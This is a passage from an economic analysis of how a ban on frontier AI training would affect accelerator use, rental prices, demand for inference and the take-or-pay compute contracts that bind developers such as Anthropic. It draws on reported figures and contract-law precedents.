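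### Companies that already switch between the two jobs

Tom's Hardware reported that Anthropic told investors it runs its computing as "a single, shared resource across all workloads". Its own software distributes the work across Amazon's Trainium chips, TPUs, and Nvidia and AMD GPUs, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity*. A company that works this way can move a chip from research to serving customers largely by changing its schedule.

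Anthropic has used the same chips for training and inference daily at Project Rainier, an Amazon data centre complex with a million Trainium2 chips in three states. Albergotti (2025), in *AWS' mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic's Claude*, reported that most of the chips ran inference and that some of them trained models in the evening. Anthropic paused the training by day, when more people were using Claude. If a ban ended the training, those chips would sit idle in the evening unless Anthropic found work that could wait until then, such as processing large batches of documents. A cloud company that charges a flat rent would lose no revenue until its customer rented fewer chips.

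Anthropic's rental of Colossus 1 was a more complete conversion. xAI built this data centre in Memphis to develop its Grok models. *SpaceX Rented Out Computing After Own Teams Had Trouble Using It* (Ludlow, 2026) reports that the data centre's new owner, SpaceX, planned to train its most advanced models across Colossus 1 and two other sites at once. The other sites were more than 10 miles away, and delays on the links, ageing network equipment and a mixture of chip types made Colossus 1 hard to include.

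xAI's Colossus 1 had about 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s and 20,000 GB200s. During training, the faster chips had to wait for the slower ones. *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design* (Tom's Hardware) cites a report by the investment bank Mirae Asset Securities, which found that xAI got only 11% of the chips' theoretical speed, compared with 40% or more at Google and Meta. Mixing chips does much less harm in inference, because a group of H100s and a group of GB200s can run separate copies of Claude without waiting for each other.

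Anthropic expected to have all of Colossus 1's GPUs within a month, and it doubled some of its usage limits on the day it announced the deal. SpaceX charged reduced fees for May and June while the capacity came into service, and $1.25 billion a month after that, according to The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month*. That fee also covers part of the newer Colossus 2 site, so it isn't the price of the older chips alone. Mirae's analysts used typical rental rates to estimate that Colossus 1 alone could earn $5–6 billion a year, or about $2.60 to $3.10 per GPU-hour.

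Colossus 1 was probably easier to convert than most sites would be after a ban. Anthropic was short of computing power and already had software for Nvidia's chips. According to Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth*, Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, said that training had already moved to Colossus 2, so the company did not have to interrupt a large run. But many of the sites that a ban would free have newer and more uniform chips than Colossus 1.

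### Reinforcement learning already uses chips for inference

A large part of research compute needs little conversion, because the attempts a model writes during reinforcement learning, called rollouts, are already inference. Rollouts take 70–80% of the time in typical jobs, according to *Fast LLM Post-training via Decoupled and Fastest-of-N Speculation* (2025). Gholipour (2026), in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, measured 49% for ordinary answers and 58% for long chains of reasoning, with a 32-billion-parameter model on 16 Huawei chips.

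Rollouts, like other decoding, depend mainly on memory bandwidth. Developers can run them on different chips from the rest of training, or in another cluster. The best chip for rollouts varies with the task. *RollArt* (2025) compared six Nvidia H20s, which have high memory bandwidth for their arithmetic speed, with two H800s, which cost the same in total and have faster arithmetic. The H800s finished a simple game called FrozenLake in as little as 53% of the H20s' time. On other tasks, the H20s took 49–79% of the H800s' time.

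Some developers use the same chips for training and inference, and switch between the two at every training step. *CTRL* (2026) reports that switching on H100s took 1% of the time for long reasoning and 7% for short answers. On consumer graphics cards it took up to 21%. Under a ban, each chip would have to switch only once, from training to inference.

### How well different chips serve users

MLPerf, an industry benchmark, measures how fast computers run standard models. Nvidia published these results for DeepSeek-R1 in September 2025, in tokens per second per chip. In the offline test, all the requests are available from the start, while in the server test they arrive over time and need quick answers.

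| System | Offline | Server |
|---|---|---|
| H200, 8 chips | 1,253 | 556 |
| GB200 NVL72, 72 chips | 4,024 | 2,327 |
| GB300 NVL72, 72 chips | 5,842 | 2,907 |

A GB200 has about 2.5 times the 8-bit arithmetic speed of an H200, but it produced 3.2 times as many tokens offline and 4.2 times as many in the server test. The H200 served 22–40% fewer tokens per H100-equivalent than the GB200. A count in H100-equivalents, which measures only arithmetic speed, overstates how much inference the older chips can do.

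The gap grows when users want fast answers. Patel and colleagues found that a GB200 rack produced up to 55 times as many tokens per chip as H100s when each user received 75 tokens per second. Older chips are better suited to bulk work that doesn't need fast answers. Better software can also make up for a good deal of lost capacity. Nvidia reported that throughput on the same GB300 racks rose by up to 2.7 times in six months.

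AMD's MI355X was competitive with Nvidia's B200 in Patel and colleagues' 8-bit tests but fell well behind when they combined 4-bit arithmetic with the other techniques that large developers use. Google's newest chip, the TPU v7, is harder to judge. Key Context's *Nvidia Wins MLPerf AI Inference Benchmarks While Google Is a No-Show Again* reports that Google did not enter it in the April 2026 round. Its specifications give it about the same balance of arithmetic and memory bandwidth as an H100. Trainium also lacks a comparable public result, but Anthropic's use of Rainier shows that Trainium can serve a frontier model on a large scale.

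Companies such as Groq and Cerebras make chips mainly for inference. These chips keep data in very fast on-chip memory, which speeds up responses to a single user but has little room for a large model. Yuan and Long calculate that DeepSeek-R1, compressed to 4 bits per parameter, would need about 1,700 Groq chips or nine of Cerebras's wafer-sized processors just to fit in memory.

GPUs freed by a ban could take some of this business. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* (2026) reports a test in which software called TileRT let eight B200s give one user 340 tokens per second, compared with a previous GPU best of 181. The software handled only one request at a time, so the speed would be expensive. But GPU owners can move their chips back to cheaper work within hours, while a company that has bought too many specialised chips may need months to rearrange its racks and cables.

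### How much a conversion would cost

The loss of capacity should be below 10% for chips of the same type, because H100s already switch jobs during reinforcement learning and lose only 1–7%. Older chips reduce the total further. If a third of the freed capacity consisted of H100s and H200s, and these served 22–40% fewer tokens than their arithmetic speed implies, total output would fall by 7–13%. Together, the two effects would reduce output by 7–22%. The 3.4 to 3.8 million H100-equivalents freed by a broad ban would then do as much inference as 2.7 to 3.5 million H100-equivalents in GB200 racks. This assumes that TPUs and Trainium convert as well as GB200s do, which no public test has measured.

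Converting a site would probably take one to three months. Colossus 1 took one or two months, and by late 2025 CoreWeave was putting newly delivered hardware into service within weeks, according to Epoch AI. Converting many sites at once could take longer, because they would need the same engineers.

At $2 an hour, an H100-equivalent left idle for a month loses $1,460 in rent. Across all the freed capacity, the loss is $5.0–5.5 billion a month. One to three idle months would cost 2–6% of the rent a chip could earn over four years. The weaker performance of older chips adds little to the loss, since their rents should already reflect it. If the conversion also permanently reduced a chip's useful capacity by up to 10%, the total loss would be 2–16% of four years' rent, or about $1,500 to $11,000 per H100-equivalent. The estimate assumes that customers are ready to rent the converted chips at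 the old price, as Anthropic was for Colossus 1.

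## Would running permitted AI fill the idle capacity?

Owners could rent out nearly all the chips that a broad ban would free, because they gain from any price above the cost of running a chip. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity for an H100 costs about 12 cents an hour, and the chip rents for about $2 an hour. How far rents would fall, and for how long, is much less certain. If capacity doubled in the year after a ban, as chips already on order arrived, rents per chip might end that year 3% to 44% below their old level, depending mostly on whether demand keeps growing once models stop improving.

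### How far rents would fall at first

The price elasticity of demand measures how strongly customers respond to a change in price. It is the percentage change in the quantity they buy divided by the percentage change in the price, leaving out the minus sign. A price cut reduces customers' total spending if the elasticity is below 1, leaves it unchanged at 1, and increases it above 1.

Suppose research takes 25% of the world's AI capacity, near the middle of the 21–32% range for the end of 2025. Everyone else then has 75 of every 100 chips. After a broad ban they can rent all 100, a third more than before. If the elasticity is the same at every price, the rent changes like this:

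new rent ÷ old rent = (1 − research share)^(1 ÷ elasticity)

With an elasticity of 0.5 the exponent is 2, and 0.75 squared is about 0.56, so rents fall by 44%.

| Elasticity | Rent per chip | Permitted users' total spending | Suppliers' total rents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −44% | −25% | −44% |
| 1 | −25% | no change | −25% |
| 2 | −13% | +15% | −13% |

Total rents fall by the same percentage as the rent per chip, because customers rent all 100 chips before and after the ban. At an elasticity of 1, suppliers lose exactly what developers used to pay for research. At 0.5 they lose more than that, because the surplus also lowers the price for customers whose work the ban doesn't affect. Over the same range of elasticities, rents would fall by 11–38% if research's share were 21%, and by 18–54% if it were 32%. If a narrow ban removed 2–3% of capacity, they would fall by 1–6%.

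The calculation assumes all chips trade at one market price, but many customers have multi-year contracts, so a fall in prices would reach suppliers gradually. The surplus would also be slightly smaller than a third, because the freed chips would lose 7–22% of their output when converted to inference.

### Which elasticity is realistic

There seems to be no published measurement of this elasticity for accelerators, but customers' behaviour gives some hints. *Anthropic floats a pause on AI development* (Buntz, 2026) reports that Uber used up a year's AI budget in four months and now caps spending at $1,500 per employee per month. Walmart has set similar caps. The Daily Upside's *OpenAI, Anthropic Speed Toward IPOs Amid Growing Scrutiny of Token Payments* reports that Microsoft, Salesforce and Meta also ration their employees' use of advanced models. A customer that always spends its whole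 budget has an elasticity of exactly 1, so if the price halves, it buys twice as much.

These companies pay for tokens, though, and chip rents are only part of a token's price. Tom's Hardware calculates that Anthropic spent 15 cents of each dollar of revenue serving customers in the first half of 2026. If chip rents fell by 25% and Anthropic passed on the whole saving, its prices would drop by less than 4%. Even customers with a price elasticity of 2 would buy only about 8% more, so the elasticity of demand with respect to chip rents would be about 0.3.

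Computing accounts for much more of the price at OpenAI. In *Can AI companies become profitable?*, Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026) estimate that OpenAI kept about 30% of its revenue after paying for inference in late 2025, so about 70 cents of each dollar went to computing. By the same reasoning, if customers' demand has an elasticity of 2, demand for chips would have an elasticity of about 1.4. Companies that host open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, probably resemble OpenAI more than Anthropic, because they have to compete on price.

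A developer with idle chips also has a reason to cut prices by more than it saves, because it has often committed to paying for the chips anyway and extra customers cost it very little. At most 34% of Anthropic's computing served paying and free users in the first half of 2026. If the company used all of its computing for customers, it could serve nearly three times as many. At an elasticity of 1, it would have to cut its prices by about two-thirds to fill that capacity. Revenue would stay the same, and the cost of serving paying customers would rise from 15% to about 43% of revenue. Anthropic could therefore make very large price cuts without selling below the direct cost of its computing.

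An elasticity of about 1 seems a reasonable central assumption for the first year. It could be closer to 0.5 in the first few months, before developers lower their prices and customers find new uses.

### Signs that customers want more than they can get

If some customers are already waiting for capacity, suppliers could rent out part of the surplus without lowering the price. Anthropic has told investors that it can't meet all the demand for Claude. In the third quarter of 2026, it took on $5 billion of computing capacity through short-term commitments, which cost significantly more than multi-year ones. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* reports that this was a main reason for the company's operating loss that quarter. The $5 billion equals about half of what Anthropic spent on computing in the quarter. It probably wouldn't have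 paid the premium unless it expected to lose more by going without the capacity.

Accelerator rents have risen too. Epoch AI put the rise in GPU prices at about 30% by May 2026. Between January and October, rents rose 160% for the H200, 120% for the newer B200 and 35% for the H100, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. The figures come from Ornn Data by way of Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm.

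*ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026), from the Russian technology site iXBT, gives 143%, 111% and 54% from the same data. Its highest and lowest figures, 143% for the H200 and 9% for the old A100, match a different measure that Asianet Newsable describes, which is how far rents stood above the level expected if a chip lost its value evenly over six years. Confusion between the two measures probably explains the disagreement. On either set of figures, rent for the H100, which makes up much of the older stock, rose far less than rent for the H200.

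iXBT reports that rents for the H100 and B200 fell to about 23% below their January level in the first quarter before recovering. Because capacity grows fairly steadily, swings this large suggest that users don't adjust their consumption much in the short run when prices change. The price elasticity of demand is therefore probably below 1, and rents would probably fall sharply if a ban suddenly released a quarter of all chips.

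The shortage is also weaker evidence than it seems that idle capacity would fill quickly, because research contributes to the shortage. Epoch AI names OpenAI and Anthropic as the most likely reason for tight supply and higher prices, and more than half of their combined computing goes to research. A broad ban would remove the research demand. If Anthropic stopped training, it might not need the expensive short-term capacity at all.

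Part of the shortage also comes from cautious buying. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told an interviewer that the company could go bankrupt if it bought enough computing for $1 trillion of revenue and took in only $800 billion. He therefore accepts the risk of not meeting all demand, as Fortune (2026) reports. Anthropic planned for tenfold growth in 2026 but grew at an annual rate of 80-fold in the first quarter, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic's Infrastructure Crisis*. A shortage caused by a wrong forecast can end within a year or two, once the company's larger orders arrive.

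Demand for open-weight models gives suppliers another use for their capacity. On Vercel, a platform that routes developers' requests to different AI models, open models handled more than half of the text in August 2026, up from 13% in April. Anthropic still received nearly two-thirds of the spending there, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*, so open models bring in much less money per token. But a specialist cloud can run them without a contract with a frontier developer, so they would be a natural fallback if its largest customer stopped training.

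### What permitted uses could take up

A broad ban would leave about three-quarters of current use legal. Combining the midpoints of the earlier ranges with Epoch AI's figures for Google, Meta and cloud providers gives a rough estimate of how the world's working capacity was divided at the end of 2025.

| Use | Share of world capacity |
|---|---|
| Research at the five leading laboratories | about 26% |
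| Inference at the same laboratories: chat, coding agents, images | about 17% |
| Clouds running OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own customers | up to 5% |
| Other uses at Google and Meta: recommendation, adverts, search, Google's cloud customers | about 18% |
| Everyone else: smaller developers, open-weight models, video, biology, robotics | about 34% |

Permitted uses would have to grow by about a third overall to fill the gap. If only inference with the leading laboratories' models grew, it would have to rise from 22% to 48% of today's capacity, or 2.2 times its current level. If only the other permitted uses grew, they would have to increase by half.

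Coding is the most likely source of growth. The freed capacity is about 3.6 million H100-equivalents, which would cost $63 billion a year to rent at $2 an hour. Uber's cap is equivalent to $18,000 per employee per year. If 15% of that went to computing, as at Anthropic, it would take about 23 million employees spending up to the cap to pay for all the freed chips. If 70% did, as at OpenAI in late 2025, 5 million would be enough. The 15% case would require $420 billion of extra revenue a year, compared with Anthropic's annualized revenue of $68 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Filling the idle capacity would therefore depend heavily on price cuts.

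Customers that already used Claude in September 2025 spent about nine times as much a year later, and the number paying at least $100,000 a year rose from about 950 to 11,900, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*. But some of the demand for Claude comes from other developers who use its answers to train their own models, a practice called distillation, which a broad ban would stop. Anthropic doesn't disclose in its filing how much revenue distillation brings in.

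Video takes a lot of computing per user, but it would matter less than coding if few people watched it. OpenAI's Sora 2 produced almost 7 million videos a day in November 2025, and Sevilla and colleagues estimate that about 330 million videos cost the company roughly $250 million. If each video costs around 80 cents, people would have to make more than 200 million a day to use the freed capacity, about 30 times the November figure.

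Free chatbots could fill the idle chips long before they earned enough to pay for them. Free users took 40–50% of OpenAI's inference computing in 2025. ChatGPT has close to a billion users and about six billion people are online, so a company with idle chips could easily find more users by loosening its usage limits. Sevilla and colleagues estimate that advertising to ChatGPT's current users could bring in $2–15 billion a year. Even the top of that range would cover less than a quarter of the $63 billion in rent.

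AI search could grow from a low base. Google's AI Mode, which answers queries with a chatbot instead of a list of links, had less than 0.2% of search activity in early 2026, according to data cited by Search Engine Journal. Recommendation systems are a steadier source of demand, and a ban wouldn't affect them. But that demand is less likely to jump, because Meta and Google could already have bought more chips for these systems if they had expected extra advertising revenue to cover the cost. Epoch AI gives no estimate for biology, robotics or audio, but their combined demand for computing would have to be very large to replace that of the five laboratories' research.

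### How quickly growth could close the gap

If permitted demand grew 2.6-fold a year while the number of chips stood still, it would grow by a third in under four months:

12 months × ln(1 ÷ 0.75) ÷ ln(2.6) = 3.6 months

Demand here means the amount customers would rent if the price didn't change. The rate of 2.6 is close to recent growth. According to accounts Tom's Hardware analysed, Anthropic spent at most $3.0 billion on serving paying and free users in the first half of 2026, up about 2.65-fold from at most $1.1 billion a year earlier. Epoch AI expected the world's capacity to grow two- to threefold in 2026, and since rents rose, total demand must have grown faster than supply.

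But not every permitted use grows as fast as the use of Claude. If inference with the leading laboratories' models grew 2.65-fold in a year and all other uses did not grow, total permitted demand would grow only 1.5-fold. The gap would then take about eight or nine months to close, again assuming no new chips.

New chips would keep arriving. Anthropic has $70 billion of spending on computing and infrastructure due over the next twelve months, about 1.8 times its annual rate in the third quarter, according to Digitec's *Anthropic's Q3 figures show a slowdown in growth*. OpenAI has forecast "low double-digit" gigawatts of data centre capacity for 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts, Epoch AI calculates that its capacity would have to grow 2.5-fold a year from 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Nvidia has also committed to buying parts for chips it has yet to deliver.

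With new capacity, the rent after a year becomes:

new rent ÷ old rent = (0.75 × growth in permitted demand ÷ growth in capacity)^(1 ÷ elasticity)

The table uses an elasticity of 1 and shows how far the rent per chip would be from its level before the ban.

| Growth in permitted demand over the year | No new chips | Capacity doubles | Capacity grows 2.6-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −25% | −63% | −71% |
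| 1.5-fold | +13% | −44% | −57% |
| 2.6-fold | +95% | −3% | −25% |
| 4-fold | +200% | +50% | +15% |

If capacity doubled each year, demand growing 2.6-fold a year would close the gap in 13 months instead of under four. If capacity grew as fast as demand, the gap would never close. With an elasticity of 0.5, rents would fall further. If capacity doubled and demand grew 1.5-fold, they would drop by 68% instead of 44%.

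Total rents can rise while rents per chip fall. In the case where rents per chip fall 44%, suppliers would collect 13% more in total than before the ban, but from twice as many chips, and they would have to pay for the new ones. Even when the gap closes, rents per chip only return to their old level. Without the ban, they would have been a third higher than that, because research demand would have continued.

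Much depends on the terms of the ban. Under MIRI's draft treaty, the treaty body could slow or stop deliveries by withholding authorisation for chip sales. That would protect rents for companies that already own accelerators and shift the loss to chipmakers.

### Would demand keep growing without new models?

All the growth rates above come from years in which developers released better models every few months. Under a broad ban, customers would have the same models next year. Matt Murphy led investments in Anthropic at the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures, which holds a stake in the company worth about $14 billion. He thinks that current models are already good enough for the market and that a shortage of computing limits demand. Inc. Russia reports that he told the Economic Times the economics of the industry wouldn't change even if progress slowed by 20–30%. A ban would be a much larger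 change, because it would stop most progress.

The Semafor column *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* similarly argues that if frontier development stopped today, current capabilities could still drive years of innovation and growth, given enough data centres. This is plausible, since companies often take years to reorganise their work around a new technology. But the column gives no figures for how quickly that would happen.

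Anthropic's prospectus contains one of the few public figures on how usage shifts as models age. More than 80% of the company's revenue in the latest quarter reported there came from models less than six months old, according to Hürriyet Daily News, and the company says that each new version of Claude has increased sales. Whether this is bad news for anyone hoping to rent out chips for ageing models depends on why customers choose the new ones, which the figure doesn't show. They may simply be switching to the newest model, in which case they would keep using the old one if no successor appeared. Or a new model may let them do work that they couldn't do before, in which case a ban would stop that source of growth.

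Evidence from competition has the same problem. Anthropic's revenue grew by 144% in the second quarter of 2026 and by 47% in the third. Zvi Mowshowitz attributes part of the slowdown to models that compared poorly with OpenAI's in practice. Daily use of OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, has risen tenfold since early August, according to Hindustan Times' *Don’t expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon*. This suggests that customers quickly leave a developer that falls behind. It is weak evidence of what they would do if every developer stopped improving at once, because they would have no better model to switch to.

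OpenAI's experience with GPT-5 comes closer to a test. GPT-5 was its flagship from August to December 2025, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken it within three months. Sevilla and colleagues compare such models to infrastructure that loses value very quickly. Yet OpenAI's monthly revenue rose from about $1 billion in July to $1.7 billion at the end of the year, so it kept growing as the flagship aged. Some of that growth may have come from GPT-5.1, an update OpenAI released in that time, or from customers who expected further improvements.

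Demand has shown signs of saturation even with new models. The newsletter Understanding AI asks whether demand for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, may be nearing its limit. Large customers have also begun to watch their bills. Hindustan Times reports that Meta and Microsoft, which spent billions of dollars on Anthropic's models, have been pushing employees to use in-house tools. This would move some inference to other chips but might not reduce the total.

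Falling costs add to the uncertainty. The price of processing a given amount of text at the same level of performance fell by 97% between the end of 2024 and autumn 2026, from $17 to 50 cents, according to a Morningstar figure quoted by Hürriyet Daily News. Much of this drop probably comes from new, smaller models that match older, larger ones, and a broad ban would mostly end that source of savings. Better software for running existing models could still bring gains like the 2.7-fold one that Nvidia reported. If chip rents stayed the same and the price elasticity of demand for tokens were 0.5, such a gain would reduce the number of chips that customers need by 39%. At an elasticity of 1 the number would not change, and at 2 they would need 2.7 times as many.

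Competition would also put pressure on prices. In July 2026 OpenAI cut the price of one of its flagship models by 80%, and in September Anthropic cut the price of Claude Opus by 20%. Open models trail closed ones by about four months on average. Under a narrow ban, open models could catch up with closed models at the legal limit, and the developers of closed models would lose most of their advantage. Under a broad ban, the gap would stay roughly the same because the developers of open models would have to stop too.

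Lower margins hurt developers more directly than they hurt chip owners. Malik Ahmed Khan, a Morningstar analyst, told Hürriyet Daily News that even a 90% price cut wouldn't shrink total spending on AI as long as usage keeps growing at its current pace. Usage would have to rise tenfold to make up for such a cut. Serving that usage would take far more chips unless software also improved, but developers would have less money per chip to pay for renting them.

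### Anthropic's delayed training run

Anthropic recently made a small, voluntary version of the change a ban would force. On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that the company had put off pretraining its next model, which it had planned to start in November, until January. It wanted to use the delay of at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of a training run. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press story, does not mention any transfer of computing to customers. Neither does The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*, which describes an earlier disclosure of delayed training in the October prospectus.

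Anthropic's shared pool of computing would have made such a transfer easy, but the amount would probably have been modest. At its third-quarter rate, the company spends about $4.6 billion on computing in six weeks, including roughly $3 billion on research. If final training runs account for 10–23% of research spending, as they do at other developers, the delay would have freed capacity worth $0.3–0.7 billion. Anthropic may just as well have used those chips for experiments or safety research.

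Later usage figures are unlikely to settle the matter. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic can check the original date or the new one. Anthropic also released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, so any rise in usage then could come from the new models as much as from extra chips. Better evidence would be an increase in usage limits that Anthropic attributed to the postponement, as it attributed an earlier increase to renting Colossus 1.

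Governments could also require or reward such a transfer. Fist, Khan and colleagues suggest in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that if automated AI research passes a danger threshold, companies should have incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to safety work and to spreading the benefits of existing AI. Under that policy, developers would keep their chips and look for customers themselves, which would probably fill the capacity faster than returning the chips to the rental market.

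### If the law also restricts the most capable agents

Inference with the leading laboratories' models takes about 20% of world capacity, including what cloud providers run for their own customers. The next table assumes that a broad ban with serving limits would stop half of this inference or, in the extreme case, all of it. The last two columns show how long the gap would last if the remaining demand grew 2.6-fold a year.

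| Case | Capacity removed | Fall in rents at elasticity 0.5 / 1 / 2 | Gap closes, no new chips | Gap closes, capacity doubling yearly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow ban | 3% | 6% / 3% / 2% | under 1 month | about 1 month |
| Broad ban | 25% | 44% / 25% / 13% | under 4 months | 13 months |
| Serving limits on half of frontier inference | 35% | 58% / 35% / 19% | 5 months | 20 months |
| Serving limits on all frontier inference | 45% | 70% / 45% / 26% | 8 months | 27 months |

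The recovery times for the last two cases are probably too short, because much of the recent growth came from coding agents, the use that serving limits would most likely restrict. If half of frontier inference continued and grew 2.65-fold in a year while other uses did not grow, the remaining demand would grow by about 30%. If capacity doubled in that year, rents would end the year 58% below their old level, assuming an elasticity of 1. If no frontier inference continued and other uses did not grow, rents would end the year 73% below their old level under the same assumptions about capacity and elasticity.

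Customers who lost access to the best agents would use weaker models for some of the same work, which would offset part of the fall in demand for computing. A programmer who could no longer leave an agent working alone for a day might still ask an older model for help with each function. But that help would take much less computing, because an agent that works for hours generates far more tokens than a person has time to read. Serving limits would therefore cost suppliers most if the limits restricted how long an agent may run unattended, even if every existing model stayed on the market.

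## Would long-term contracts protect suppliers?

A fall in rental prices hurts a supplier only on chips for which it has to find a new customer. Frontier developers have committed years in advance to pay for much of their computing, whether or not they use it, and a ban on training would give them few legal grounds to stop paying. For the first year or two, these contracts would probably protect suppliers on capacity that is already running. The protection would weaken later if developers ran short of money, and it would not cover chips whose delivery the ban prevented.

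### From delivery to payment

Under a take-or-pay contract for computing power, the customer usually owes nothing until the supplier delivers. For example, SpaceX's deal to rent chips to Google runs until June 2029 and is worth about $30 billion. SpaceX had until 30 September to provide the chips, plus a month's grace, after which Google could cancel (The Straits Times, *SpaceX inks $38.7 billion computing power deal with Google*, 2026).

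The customer then checks that the equipment works as promised and accepts it. Under Anthropic's contract with the specialist cloud Nscale, for example, Nscale can bill only for capacity that it has delivered and Anthropic has accepted.

After acceptance, the customer owes either a fixed fee for reserved chips or a minimum amount of total spending. Anthropic must spend at least $110 billion on Amazon's cloud by April 2036 and pay any shortfall, according to Mint's *Explained*. If it had bought only $80 billion of services by then, it would owe another $30 billion for services it never used. A cloud company that can collect the shortfall every year would be much better protected during a ban than one that has to wait until the end of a ten-year term.

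A customer can usually leave early only if the supplier commits a material (serious) breach of contract and doesn't fix it in time. Some contracts also let either side leave after giving notice, which makes the full contract value much less certain. Google and SpaceX can each end their deal on 90 days' notice, so at any moment SpaceX can rely on about $2.8 billion of future fees, rather than the full $30 billion.

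### What Anthropic has promised to pay

Anthropic's prospectus gives an unusually full account of such contracts. Tom's Hardware lists the main deals and the conditions for leaving them.

| Supplier | Amount | Term | Anthropic's right to leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom (leases of TPU equipment) | About $161.2 billion | Five-year leases, some starting in 2026 and more from 2027 | None, except on default |
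| Google | At least $114.5 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Unfixed material breach by Google |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Unfixed material breach by Amazon |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to May 2033 | Unfixed material breach by Microsoft, or capacity not delivered |
| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | 90 days' notice, once initial periods end in January and March 2027 |
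| Nscale | Up to $44.6 billion | Into 2033 | Missed delivery or availability targets, or unfixed material breach |
| Lambda | About $41.3 billion | Into 2034 | $34.9 billion can end if Lambda doesn't secure a site in time; otherwise missed delivery or unfixed breach |
| AMD | Expected to exceed $20 billion | First capacity in 2027 | Unfixed material breach by AMD |

Anthropic's total is larger because it has also signed other agreements, including data centre leases. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that the company owes $70.7 billion in the 12 months after September 2026 and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. Anthropic expects to pay almost all of the rest between 2031 and 2045. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026) reports a further $150–175 billion of possible payments under deals without fixed dollar amounts. These deals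 probably include AMD's chips and a reservation of TPUs for 2028–2031.

Most of Anthropic's planned spending with its suppliers would be hard to get out of. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout* reports that about 80% of the $518 billion Anthropic then planned to spend with six partners was non-cancellable or payable regardless of use. The ceiling on spending with SpaceXAI has since risen from $84.5 billion to $120.5 billion, and the minimum for Microsoft from $31.4 billion to $44.9 billion. Broadcom, Google, Amazon and Microsoft now account for $431 billion of the six partners' $571 billion, so the locked-in share has fallen to about 75%.

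SpaceXAI has much weaker protection. Anthropic expects full delivery in December 2026, when it will pay SpaceXAI about $3.1 billion a month, or $37 billion a year. But IBTimes UK's *Misanthropic and Evil* notes that either side can cancel on 90 days' notice after the initial periods, so Anthropic could leave between about April and June 2027. If a ban made its research chips redundant, Anthropic would have good reason to leave or demand a lower price. Anthropic reportedly accounted for 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter.

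Anthropic's own customers have committed to far less than it has. Many can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). In June 2026 Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of contracted future revenue, which would cover less than two months of the $70.7 billion it must pay over the year. It has begun offering discounts to customers who accept multi-year minimums, which would shift some of the risk to them.

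### Would a ban excuse payment?

Contracts often contain a force majeure clause, which excuses a party when listed events beyond its control prevent it from performing. Government orders are commonly listed. But courts read these clauses narrowly. In *Kel Kim v. Central Markets* (1987), New York's highest court held that a clause normally excuses a party only if it specifically includes the event that prevents performance. A ban on training would not prevent Anthropic from paying rent, and commercial contracts often say that force majeure doesn't excuse payment at all.

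A change-of-law clause would help a developer more, because it can let a party renegotiate the price or leave when a new law forbids the service or makes it more expensive. None of the exits Tom's Hardware lists covers a change in law. Another clause in the contracts could still allow a suspension or a price review, and this is probably the largest legal uncertainty for suppliers.

Without a clause releasing it from the contract, a developer would have to rely on general contract law. The doctrine of impracticability excuses a party if an unexpected event makes its own performance extremely difficult, and a new government order can count as such an event. The doctrine mostly helps suppliers, who have to deliver and run the chips, because a customer only has to pay, and paying would still be legal under a ban.

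Frustration of purpose fits a developer's situation better. It can excuse a customer who is still able to pay but whose main reason for making the contract has disappeared. Two wartime cases from California show how much depends on whether any valuable use remains. In *20th Century Lites v. Goodman* (1944), the court excused a restaurant from paying for rented neon signs after the government banned outdoor lighting at night. In *Lloyd v. Murphy* (1944), a tenant had leased a site to sell new cars shortly before the government restricted their sale. The landlord offered to let him use the site for other businesses, and the state's supreme court held him to the lease because it still had value.

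A data centre under a broad ban resembles the car dealer's site much more than the neon signs. The developer can still lawfully run existing models on every chip, and Anthropic already uses its chips for both research and customers. Lower profit from the permitted use wouldn't normally excuse a developer from its contract. It would have a better argument under a ban that also limited serving, especially if the contract let it run only its own frontier models. But a court might still ask whether the developer could use the chips for older models or rent them to someone else.

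Courts also ask whether the parties could have foreseen the event. Anthropic would struggle to argue that a slowdown was unforeseeable. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive called for slower progress in AI in September. A developer that paused voluntarily would have an even weaker case, because it would have caused the drop in demand itself.

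Equipment leases can be stricter still. Under Article 2A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which nearly every US state has adopted, a business that leases equipment through a finance company generally has to keep paying once it accepts the equipment. Lawyers call this a "hell or high water" obligation. Anthropic recently arranged a lease of this general kind, in which a new company financed by banks and the investment firm Blackstone will buy $63 billion of Broadcom equipment and lease it to Anthropic.

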